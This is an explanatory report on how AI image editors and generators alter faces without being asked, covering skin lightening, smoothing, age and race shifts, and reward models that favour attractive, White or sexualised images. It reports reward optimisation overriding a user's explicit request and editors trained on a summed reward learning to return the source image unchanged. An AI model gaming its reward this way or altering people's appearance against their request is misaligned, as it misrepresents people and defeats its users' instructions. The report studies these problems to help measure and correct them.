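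The blurred copy suggested earlier for attractiveness ratings can also separate the two effects here. Suppose a program estimates that a woman is 61 in the source image, 55 in a copy blurred to match the edit's skin texture, and 53 in the edited image. Smoothing then accounts for six of the eight years. The evaluator can check whether the other two years come from a change in the shape of her face by marking fixed points, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the jaw, and comparing the distances between them in the source and edited images.

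Software built only to make faces more attractive can also make them look younger. *Regression Guided Strategy to Automated Facial Beauty Optimization through Image Synthesis* (2025) describes a program that alters a face to raise its predicted beauty score. Almost all of the program's outputs had clearer skin, often with fewer wrinkles, and some had a slightly more defined jaw. When an audit finds both higher attractiveness and lower apparent age, both results may therefore come from the same skin smoothing.

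### Generated faces and the taxonomy of beauty traits

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how text-to-image generators draw beauty and ugliness. They listed facial features, skin descriptions and other aspects of appearance, then asked GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral adjectives to go with them. From these they built 1,496 short prompts, such as "a charming man" or "a man with deep wrinkles", divided equally between men, women and non-binary people.

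The researchers gave each prompt to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, both as written and after a language model had expanded it into a longer description. This produced 5,984 images. They then chose 300 prompts and had people rate the four images from each, or 1,200 in all. Three people rated each image. The 60 raters were all women or non-binary people aged 20 to 35 who lived in the UK and used visual social media.

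The raters judged 74% of the people in the images to be between 18 and 34, and another 2.4% to be under 18. They put 86.5% in the three lightest types on the Fitzpatrick skin tone scale, including 45.2% in the lightest. Agreement between raters was fairly good, at 0.67 for age and 0.77 for skin tone, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Flattering language doesn't explain the young faces, because positive, negative and neutral prompts produced no significant overall difference in age. The extra description step made no significant difference either. The person's gender did matter. For example, with negative prompts, raters saw non-binary people as about half an age band younger than women.

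Adults under 35 are a minority in the UK, so the images lean young by that standard. But the prompts were about looks, and some named features linked to age, such as wrinkles or grey hair. The 74% therefore depends on the mix of prompts. It can't show how old people would be in pictures from everyday requests, or that a generator made anyone younger. The study is better evidence of what the two generators associate with descriptions of appearance.

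Some images seemed to contradict their prompts. The prompt for a man with deep wrinkles, given directly to the generators, produced men without obvious wrinkles, and a request for a woman with narrow lips produced women with fuller ones. These would be contrary changes if an editor made them to a photograph. However, they are selected examples, and the ratings of how well images matched their prompts did not show a general failure to draw unflattering features. Images of women from negative prompts received some of the best match ratings. Dinkar and colleagues concluded that the results only partly supported their hypothesis that generators erase such features.

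### Negative prompts

Some image software accepts a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture. At each step, the network makes one prediction for the user's prompt and another for the negative prompt. The software combines them using a weight, w:

prediction = negative + w × (prompt − negative)

A weight above 1 moves the result past the prompt's own prediction, away from the negative prompt's prediction. As a simplified example, suppose one number in the prediction represents how visible a scar should be. It is 0.2 for the prompt and 0.3 for a negative prompt containing "disfigured". With a weight of 4, the result is 0.3 + 4 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.1, so the software removes the scar even though the prompt alone would have left a faint one.

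Dinkar and colleagues found "disfigured face" and "deformed" in the negative prompt that Freepik suggests for F-Lite. The suggested list for another model, Realistic Vision, includes "ugly" and "mutilated". Many of the terms in these lists are meant to prevent drawing errors such as extra limbs, but words like "disfigured" also describe real people's faces.

Dinkar and colleagues argue that developers actively perpetuate beauty standards through such lists. Developers do use the lists to advise users to avoid "ugly" pictures. But the researchers used no negative prompts themselves, so the lists can't explain the young, light-skinned people in their images. The study also doesn't measure how the listed words change a face. A researcher could test this by generating the same scarred face with and without "disfigured" in the negative prompt, using the same starting noise.

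### Age changes in edited portraits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, the study that found widespread skin lightening, provides the best available evidence on age in editing. Its judges scored the change in apparent age from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the person looks the same age to within five years, 2 means 5 to 15 years younger, and 1 means at least 15 years younger. Scores of 4 and 5 are the equivalent changes toward looking older.

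The averages are close to 3, but this doesn't rule out drift, because one of the 20 instructions asked the editors to show the person thirty years older. A good edit for that instruction should score 5, which raises the average. The table gives the published averages and the lowest possible averages for the other 19 instructions, calculated by assuming that every ageing edit scored 5. The adjusted human figures are approximate because the researchers sampled the instructions equally overall but not necessarily for each editor.

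| Editor | VLM judges, all edits | VLM judges, adjusted | Human raters, 500 edits | Human raters, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.99 | 2.88 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.00 | 2.89 | 3.09 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 2.94 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 2.86 |

FLUX.2-dev would average 2.78 if 22% of its edits made people look 5 to 15 years younger and the rest made no visible difference. The human ratings imply 12% for the same editor and about 1% for Step1X-Edit. Any tendency toward younger faces in these scores is therefore small.

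The scale could easily hide a real shift toward younger faces, though. An editor that took four years off everybody would score exactly 3. The rounding rule that may have exaggerated skin lightening would also make people seem older than the two VLM judges rated them. The judges' prompt also included the person's age, which could have influenced their scores.

Several instructions suggest an age without asking for one. An editor might make a "senior executive" look older or a professional athlete look younger. One instruction placed the person in an area reserved for pregnant passengers, which could lead an editor to make a 70-year-old woman look younger. Changes like these show what an editor associates with a role, but they are poor evidence of how it changes someone's apparent age when the request has nothing to do with age.

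The study also doesn't report age changes by the age of the person in the source image, although it has 14 portraits in each of six age groups, from people in their twenties to people over 70. If the editors made the youngest people look older and the oldest look younger, as in the earlier example of a pull toward 33, the average could stay near 3. Researchers could test this with the existing scores by excluding the instructions about ageing.

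The million-image study by Nair and colleagues found more overedits on older faces, and several of the image editors it tested preserved younger people's identities better. Neither result shows whether the edits made older people look younger. In the CelebSET photographs, "old" meant 50 to 60, so those results don't cover people in their seventies or eighties.

The remaining evidence is individual cases, such as Mischa Anouk Smith's smoother skin and the reduced wrinkles in Ilyosbekov's surgery previews. They show that an editor can remove signs of age without being asked, but they are too few to establish drift.

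A suitable test would use photographs of several hundred people of known age, from their twenties to their eighties. The instruction should change something that reveals little about age, such as the colour of a jacket. A hat would be a poor choice because it can hide grey or thinning hair. With null edits as a control, the evaluator could report the average change in apparent age for each decade of life. No such paired test of instruction-based editors appears to exist as of late 2026.

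### A newsletter photo with smoother skin

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes skin grow too quickly and blister easily. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* reported that a photo of her in a workplace newsletter had lost visible signs of the condition. In the photo, her skin was smoother, and the redness and the hard skin on her hands were gone. She said it was jarring not to recognise the person in the picture.

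Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange the newsletter's images, not to change how anyone looked. If that was the whole instruction, the change to the skin was unrequested and contrary to a staff newsletter's purpose of showing what colleagues look like. But nobody has established how it happened. Canva, the design software company, said that it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into the case. A person might have chosen a retouching tool, or another program might have altered the photo before it reached the newsletter. The original file, the instruction and a record of each editing step would help establish the cause.

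Morgan said that the change diminished the challenges she had overcome, a concern that a measure of skin texture can't capture. In the BBC's *Rare skin condition leads to stares and comments from strangers*, Morgan, then 26, said she hoped greater awareness would lead to better representation of visible disabilities in popular culture.

### Requests to make someone look "normal"

BBC Wales tested five AI tools on photographs of people with visible differences, with the instruction "make this person normal". According to Tech Times UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences in the first test and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused, with replies about the importance of identity and representation. On a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok again made the edit.

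These edits were requested, so they are not examples of drift. "Normal" is vague, but a user who sends that instruction with a photo of someone with a facial difference most likely wants the difference removed. The edits were even good by the usual measures, because the tools changed the face and kept the rest. The objection is to the request itself and to the tools' making edits that imply a person with a scar isn't normal.

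The refusals don't measure drift either, because a tool could refuse to make someone "normal" and still fade their birthmark when asked only to change the background. Gemini also responded differently to two photographs, so a single attempt is weak evidence of a tool's usual behaviour.

Katie Piper's complaint about Grok also concerns requested edits. Piper, a British television presenter and campaigner, has had hundreds of operations since an acid attack in 2008. Tech Times UK reports that someone uploaded her photo and asked Grok to "fix her face", while Wetherill (2026), in *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI*, gives the request as "make her look normal". In both accounts, Grok did what the user asked, but Piper had not agreed to the edit. Nikki Lilly, a British presenter with a facial difference, has described similar edits by strangers. In Marie Claire's *I Had To Grieve My Old Appearance*,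 she says people who alter someone's appearance with AI "are erasing part of their identity".

Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of AI Wales, told reporters that AI systems are more likely to reproduce patterns that are common in their training material. This could explain both the requested edits and a case like Morgan's. The charity Changing Faces estimates that five million people in the UK, or about one in 14, have a visible difference, but any particular scar or skin condition is far rarer. In the earlier freckles example, the rarest features were the most likely to disappear when an editor had to fill in lost detail, but nobody has tested whether this happens to scars.

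The portrait audit partly tests the opposite case, because some of its instructions asked for a disability or facial marks. In one example, an editor returned a nearly identical photo when asked to show a man with a congenital disability. In another, an editor asked to show a woman as a wheelchair user only changed the lighting slightly. But an editor also failed to show a White man as a housekeeper, and the paper doesn't break down the failures by instruction, so the examples could reflect weak editing in general rather than a tendency to avoid depicting disability.

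### Why an identity score can miss a scar

Face-recognition software analyses only the face, so it could not have detected the missing hard skin on Morgan's hands. Even on the face, a small mark may have little effect on the score. Many of these programs first shrink the face to 112 by 112 pixels. If a face is 140 millimetres wide and fills the picture, a scar two millimetres wide becomes about one and a half pixels wide.

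Software trained to recognise people whether or not they wear make-up may also give little weight to marks on the skin, so a high score from it doesn't show that an edit preserved a scar.

Removing a large scar that changes the shape of the nose or mouth is more likely to lower the score. But the best-match method that Nair and colleagues used could still hide the removal. If one of the comparison photos predates the injury, the edited image could match that photo better than an accurate picture would.

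The overediting matrix would also miss the loss of scars, birthmarks or wrinkles, because it has no entry for them. An evaluator would have to add each feature and check it separately.

### Checking each feature

A feature-by-feature check starts with a list of what is visible in the source image, made before anyone sees the edit. An evaluator could then check the edit against this list, which could resemble the descriptions in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. Its researchers added these descriptions to their editing instructions and meant them to include distinctive features such as wrinkles, birthmarks and dimples. One description of a White man in his sixties included "deep laugh lines around the eyes".

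The evaluator then looks for each feature in the edited image and measures it.

| Feature in the source image | What to record after the edit |
|---|---|
| Scar | Length, and contrast with the surrounding skin |
| Birthmark or mole | Position, area and colour |
| Redness or hard skin | Area affected, including hands and neck |
| Wrinkles | Number and depth of lines around the eyes and mouth |
| Uneven eyes or mouth | Distances between fixed points on each side |

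Each feature is also labeled as kept, fainter, gone or covered by the requested edit. Suppose the source images contain 200 visible scars, the instruction is to add a scarf, and the scarf covers 20 of them. The edit removes 27 of the other 180, or 15%. Null edits, which ask the editor to change nothing, remove 9 of the same 180, or 5%. The editor therefore removes some scars without any requested change, and the scarf instruction adds ten percentage points to the loss.

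The evaluator should also count new scars. If the editor removes 27 of 180 scars and adds 3, the total falls to 156, and most of the errors are removals. If it removes 27 and adds 27, it has still misrepresented many people, but the number of scars has not drifted.

A VLM judge could do the first pass, but people need to check its work. In the study by Nair and colleagues, Gemini's labels sometimes differed from people's even for obvious features such as hats and hair. The person in the photograph is the best one to check the list, because a stranger may mistake a faint scar for a shadow or a birthmark for a temporary blemish.

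## Training signals that favour attractive faces

Many image models are trained with rewards for pictures people like. If people prefer pictures of good-looking people, this training could teach a model to draw more attractive faces, even if its developers didn't intend it. The preference could enter when developers filter the training pictures, and again during preference tuning. Researchers have found evidence at both stages, but mostly in models that generate faces from text. Editing models are often also rewarded for leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged, which may cancel some of the effect.

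### Filtering by aesthetic score

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small program that predicts how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to select about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI then trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection.

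Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined which captions were more common among pictures that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. For each word, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score))]

A positive value means the word appears in the captions of high-scoring pictures more often than chance would predict. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value among the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 of those captions. The filter was more likely to remove pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

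Captions that mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to pass than those that mentioned European, Caucasian or Latino people, so the results for race don't suggest a simple preference for light skin. But captions rarely point out that someone is White, and a search for "white" also finds captions about white objects, such as flowers.

The scores reflect the taste of a fairly small group. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography competition site. Another 34% were AI-generated, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for those. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and said in a video that he had weighted the three sets by his "subjective taste".

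Taylor and colleagues did not measure how attractive the people in the pictures were, so their audit shows a preference for pictures of women rather than for attractive faces. A filter could also favour attractive people indirectly. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a report on a combined image generator and editor, describes annotators who choose pictures for a later stage of training. Half of each picture's score is for aesthetics, and "flat casual snapshots" get a zero, which eliminates them. The scoring guide doesn't mention people's looks, but professional photographs tend to show better-looking people in more flattering light. Such a filter could help explain why the generated faces that Alvero and colleagues tested scored so far above everyday snapshots.

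### Ranking faces by picture quality

Preference tuning starts with people comparing pictures. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett tested whether an attractive face makes people rate the picture itself more highly. They showed 47 people 20 sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

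The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so AI drawing errors could not affect the result. Participants tended to give the face they found more attractive a higher rank when judging either aesthetics (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Faces that looked more trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

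These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the tendency. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first. Good lighting also makes a face look more attractive, so some of the higher ranks could fairly reflect the quality of the photography. A study with separate raters and several photographs of each person could test both possibilities.

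The same tendency could affect public leaderboards. On LMArena, users choose between pictures from two anonymous models, and the site turns their choices into Elo ratings. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each side wins:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Mannering and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a leaderboard using their participants' choices. They first matched less attractive real photographs (average rating 34.1) against more attractive AI faces (67.9). The AI faces finished 124 points ahead on average, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. By comparison, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entire preference-tuning stage of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 raised its text-to-image rating by 78 points.

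When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was also smaller, at about 10 points instead of 34. Among participants who judged fidelity, the more attractive real faces did not lead. The researchers chose matchups that favoured one side's looks, so the simulation shows that attractive faces could skew a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure how much they skew any real one.

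### What reward models score highly

A reward model learns to predict choices like these. In the usual method, it gives each picture a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two pictures are equally good but people choose the one with the more attractive face 60% of the time, the reward scores that best fit those choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The choices alone don't show whether people liked the picture or the person, so the reward model learns a single score that combines both.

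Mannering and colleagues tested five reward models trained on human preferences: PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. They also tested the LAION predictor and CLIP, which were not trained on the same kind of preference data. They used an older editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 celebrity photographs, which produced 16,000 pictures. They then correlated each model's score with the strength of each edit. The table shows the correlations when the caption was "a photo of a face".

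| Program | "Attractive" | Strongest other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 (1st) | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 (1st) | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 (1st) | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 (1st) | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 (4th) | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| LAION predictor | Not in top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
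| CLIP | Not in top five | Heavy make-up −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five preference models. Several of these models started as versions of CLIP, which showed no such pattern, so the preference for attractive faces probably came from the human choices. The LAION predictor's five strongest correlates also included earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache, which fits the preference for pictures of women that Taylor and colleagues found.

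Pale skin was not among the five strongest correlates for any of the seven programs. A weaker link could still exist, but the test gives little support to the idea that reward models directly favour lighter skin.

"Attractive" may have come first partly because it combines several other attributes. The editing program learned the word's meaning from CelebA's labels, and when it makes a face more attractive, it may also make it younger or slimmer. The researchers acknowledge that the program can also change other parts of the picture. The correlation also depended on the captions, since detailed ones written by a language model weakened it for most of the reward models and removed it for ImageReward.

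Tests on unedited photographs avoid the problem of imperfect edits. HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real photographs, had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness ratings in both SCUT-FBP5500 and CelebA. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in its scores (0.35²). In a regression that drops weak predictors as a penalty increases, "attractive" lasted until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

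Even a modest correlation between scores and attractiveness can have a visible effect when software selects from many pictures. If both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 pictures raises expected attractiveness by about 1.77r standard deviations, or 0.62 when r = 0.35. Preference tuning applies a similar pressure repeatedly. The increase would be smaller in an editor, where all 16 candidates show the same person and so vary less in attractiveness.

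### Raising the reward on purpose

Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models change faces by using them to tune two image generators. They used HPSv2.1 to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and PickScore to tune a generator trained on celebrity faces. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 pictures and estimated attractiveness with a program trained on the CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500 labels. Average attractiveness rose in both generators, and the faces became younger and more female. PickScore tuning also often turned non-White faces into White ones.

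Some of the increase may come from better drawing, because tuning also removed visible faults, and a face with misshapen eyes is likely to get a low attractiveness score.

Another experiment changed the starting noise and left the generator alone. In a method called ReNO, the software generates a picture, scores it, and calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score. It then generates the picture again from the adjusted noise:

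new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × reward(picture, prompt)]

Here η is the step size, K limits how the noise can change, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The researchers gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps with HPSv2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo.

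HPSv2.1 is meant to reward pictures that match the prompt, but here it gave higher scores to pictures that matched it less well. This is strong evidence that a reward model can override a direct request about someone's looks. Drawing faults are also less likely to explain a rise this large, because PixArt-α had produced suitably unattractive faces before the optimisation.

In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 people changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly everyone whose apparent age group changed looked younger. The age and gender shifts occurred with prompts for an attractive face, an unattractive face and just a "face". A classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this test could not show a change in race.

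### Changes in apparent race

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ReNO to test whether rewards change a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. Generators often produce little variety for prompts such as "photo of a doctor", so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would give, for example, an Asian woman. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, although the search didn't always succeed. They then ran the reward optimisation with the neutral prompt and classified the person before and after.

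Non-White people came to look White in 89.2% of cases under the HPS reward model and 76.1% under the ImageReward model, compared with 36.2% under CLIP. Nearly everyone who looked White at the start still did at the end.

Starting noise found by a special search may be unstable, so any adjustment might return the picture to the generator's usual White doctor. To check this, the researchers set λ to −1, which made the software lower the reward. Non-White people kept their apparent race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward some people from other groups came to look Black. If the pictures had simply returned to the generator's typical face, lowering the reward should also have made people look White, so the reward itself must have caused much of the change.

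The classifier is a weaker point. It compared each picture's CLIP embedding with those of people in the Chicago Face Database, who had reported their own race. HPS began as a version of CLIP, and the search for starting noise also used CLIP. Some of the changes might therefore be clearer in CLIP's numbers than to a human viewer. This shared ancestry is unlikely to explain all of the shift, though, because CLIP itself caused a much smaller one when it served as the reward. (The rewards also had different weights, so the comparison is rough.)

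The researchers also scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward usually ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the caption was negative, such as "a photo of a dishonest person". These rankings help explain why raising the scores made people look White. ImageReward's low scores for narrow eyes in the Southampton test may be related to this pattern, but celebrities' eyes also narrow when they smile.

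A reward model can favour White faces without strongly favouring pale skin, because hair and facial features also affect apparent race. The two studies also tested different things, since making one celebrity paler is a smaller change than replacing a Black doctor with a White one. Together, the studies suggest that reward models explain changes in apparent race better than they explain the widespread skin lightening in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*.

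Across both studies, the direction of the gender change depended on the reward model and the prompt. With occupation prompts, for example, ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men, and CLIP more than 26%.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested full-body prompts, such as a person eating pizza or holding a book. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and the increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women. This may be partly because PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous web users, who picked the picture they liked better. An audit limited to faces would miss these unrequested changes.

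These experiments used fast, older generators and optimised a single reward strongly, usually for 100 steps. They also had no source image to show what the person should look like.

### Rewards in current products

Preference tuning is common, but models can make unrequested changes without it. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation for all 18 open-weight models on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. Bagel was one of the three without it, but its editing version made many overedits in tests by Nair and colleagues. FLUX.2-dev, which changed people's apparent race most often in the portrait audit, was one of the five with unclear documentation.

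Some developers deliberately reward attractiveness. For text-to-image generation, the portrait reward described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* "specifically optimizes facial attractiveness" (Xu et al.). Human annotators scored portraits for attractiveness and for the realism of skin and hair, and a vision-language model learned to predict their scores. However, the separate aesthetic reward discourages one kind of airbrushing, because its annotators marked down "unnatural smoothing".

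Alibaba's developers kept this reward separate from editing by tuning one copy of the model for generation and another for editing. They then trained a final model to imitate whichever copy suited the task. A preference learned from portraits could still carry over to edits during this last step, but nothing in the editing stage directly rewards it.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version with all the rewards at once. In their published portrait edits, this version changed people's identities more noticeably than the final model did. This would make sense if the rewards for generation interfered with editing. However, these are selected examples, and nobody scored the faces for attractiveness.

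*JoyAI-Image* provides a more direct link, because its developers used HPSv3 to tune the editor itself. They used it to make edits look more natural, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score instruction following and consistency with the source image. Suppose one candidate edit keeps a woman's face as it was and another makes it more attractive. Training favours the original face if HPSv3 adds 0.3 points for the more attractive one and Gemini's consistency score deducts 0.5, but it favours the more attractive face if Gemini misses the change and deducts nothing. *JoyAI-Image* doesn't measure which happens in practice.

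Researchers still use older preference models in new editing methods. *FASTER* (2026) edits pictures to raise their ImageReward score, then checks the results with measures that include HPSv2 and an aesthetic score. If these measures favour the same kinds of faces, a prettier face could score as an improvement.

However, general reward models may be too crude to favour one style of retouching. *BeautyGRPO* (2026), which presents a method for requested face retouching, argues that these models focus on overall quality and miss the balance between smooth skin and natural texture. Its developers therefore collected new preferences and trained a separate reward model. If this argument is right, general preference models are less likely to cause subtle skin smoothing than larger changes, such as a younger or slimmer face.

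Faces can also become more attractive without any reward for beauty, for example when an editor fills in lost detail from typical faces. Preference tuning does not by itself determine how attractive a model's faces will be, since automated scoring showed smaller gaps between generated and photographed faces for some newer generators.

### Rewards for leaving the picture alone

Reward models built for editing can compare the edited image with the source image, and several introduced in 2026 penalise unrequested change. *Unified Thinker* (2026), for example, uses a VLM judge that scores each edit from 1 to 5 on whether the regions outside the instruction stayed the same. The judge gives separate scores for realism and for how well the edit matches the instruction, and the software combines the three scores.

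Adding the scores for instruction following and preservation can teach an editor to leave photographs unchanged. If each score is out of 5, an unchanged photograph gets 0 + 5 = 5, while a clumsy attempt at the edit might get 2 + 2 = 4. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) reports that editors trained on a weighted sum learned to return the original picture. Its solution is to make credit for preservation depend on following the instruction. In a simple version that multiplies the two scores, the unchanged photograph would get 0 × 5 = 0 and the clumsy edit 2 × 2 = 4.

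A penalty also works only if the reward model detects the change. In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often reward models agreed with people about which of two edits better preserved the source. They then used each reward model to tune Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 and had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol score the resulting edits for unrequested change. In the last column of the table, a higher score means fewer unrequested changes.

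| Reward model | Agreement with people | Score after tuning, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 8.83 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 8.92 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 8.70 |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7% | 8.61 |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 65.4% | 8.29 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 59.0% | 8.21 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 9.02 |

When choosing between two edits, the five existing reward models did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Four of them led the editor to make more unrequested changes. FIRM-8B, the reward model from *Trust Your Critic*, was one of the four, so combining scores sensibly isn't enough if the scores themselves are poor.

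The five did no better on the preservation preference pairs from *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, agreeing with people 52% to 61% of the time. PreserveReward-27B reached 84.6%. It was trained on 12,231 examples with preservation scores, along with close-up crops of matching regions in the two pictures, which helped it learn to detect small changes that are easy to miss in the full image.

This is the best evidence that tuning an editor can increase unrequested change, and that a better reward can reduce it. But the differences are small, and the scores come from a VLM judge. The test also covers all kinds of pictures and doesn't record which way faces changed, so an editor could get a better score by keeping backgrounds and objects intact while still smoothing skin.

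People's judgments of preservation could also be biased. Raters who like a flattering change may penalise it less than an unflattering one of the same size. A researcher could test this by editing the same faces to look slightly more and slightly less attractive, then asking people how well each edit preserved the original.

### Correcting the scores and the instructions to raters

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove attractiveness from reward scores after training. They estimated the attractiveness of each face, A, and adjusted the original score, S:

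adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

If a reward model adds about 2 points for each unit of attractiveness, β₀ should be close to −2. The software chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise:

(average squared change in score) + λ × (mutual information between A and the adjusted score)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. In this formula, λ sets the weight given to independence relative to keeping the original scores.

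The researchers tested the correction on 50,000 pictures from five generators, using 1,000 from each to set its values and the other 9,000 to check the result. Across four reward models, the correlation between attractiveness and reward ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

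The method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the reward model. But the researchers did not use the corrected scores to tune an image model, so it is unknown whether doing so would stop the model from making faces more attractive. Strong optimisation could exploit any remaining correlation between the corrected scores and attractiveness. The correction also inherits any bias in the program that estimates attractiveness.

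For an editor, the source image allows a more direct correction. When an instruction has nothing to do with looks, the reward could include a penalty for any change in estimated attractiveness:

reward − c × |A(edited) − A(source)|

The constant c sets the size of the penalty, which would apply equally to making someone more or less attractive. The developer could turn the penalty off for requests such as adding make-up. Neither PreserveReward nor the Qwen editing rewards include a term like this.

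Developers can also reduce the bias earlier by changing what they ask raters. PickScore's raters had to click the image they "personally prefer", while ImageReward's instructions emphasised fidelity, harmlessness and a match with the prompt. ImageReward's raters also described each picture and scored its quality before ranking it, which may have made them pay more attention to the picture than to the person. ImageReward's scores had the weakest link with attractiveness among the five preference models. This fits the user study, in which asking about fidelity reduced but did not remove the preference for attractive faces.

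Participants who took longer over the survey also seemed less influenced by attractiveness, but with only 47 people the relationship was not statistically significant. A larger experiment could randomly assign raters to different instructions and time limits, train a reward model on each set of choices, and compare the resulting faces. It would need to measure race as well as attractiveness, because ImageReward still made about three-quarters of non-White people look White in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

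## Whether the drift amounts to imposing learned values

Some critics regard aesthetic drift as more than a fault in image software. To them, a model that beautifies someone who only asked for a hat is a small example of AI systems imposing values learned in training. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar charge about image generators, arguing that tuning every model to one standard of beauty puts developers' values ahead of users' wishes. Applied to faces, the argument has four premises:

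1. The model's changes lean consistently in one direction.
2. The model learned this lean from judgements of what is better, and not only from what is common.
3. The lean acts without the user's request, or against it.
4. A lean with these features deserves to be called a value being imposed.

Experiments can test the first three, but the fourth depends on what "value" and "imposed" mean. The first three must also hold for the same model and the same trait. If one editor lightens skin and a different generator has learned from raters to draw attractive faces, neither case is enough to establish the conclusion.

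### A consistent direction

The best evidence that edits drift in a consistent direction concerns skin tone. On the scale in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, where scores above 3 mean lighter skin, VLM judges gave average scores of 3.70 to FLUX.2-dev, 3.52 to Qwen-Image-Edit and 3.51 to Step1X-Edit.

A sceptic could reply that results differ too much between models and measures. People saw only about a third as much lightening as the judges did, and many of the "exact replica" chains made skin darker. Scoring programs rated Nano Banana Pro's generated faces less attractive than photographs on average, while people rated them more attractive.

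Models differ too much to support the claim that AI models in general favour light skin, but a particular editor may still do so. Disagreement between measures is more serious when it concerns the direction of a shift rather than its size. For the three portrait editors, the judges and the human raters both saw lightening and disagreed only about how much. The measured shifts in age are too small to establish a direction, and hardly anyone has measured the attractiveness of faces before and after ordinary edits.

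A preference can move different faces in different directions. An editor that favoured one apparent age would pull both younger and older faces toward it. An editor that filled in typical faces would do the same. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to find out where the target age came from.

### Better, or only more common

A standard formula separates the two sources. In a common form of preference tuning, training raises the reward but penalises the network for moving far from its starting point. If training worked perfectly, the odds of the model drawing picture A instead of picture B would be:

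odds after tuning = odds before tuning × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The odds before tuning reflect what the model learned from its training pictures, and the other factor reflects the judgements built into the reward.

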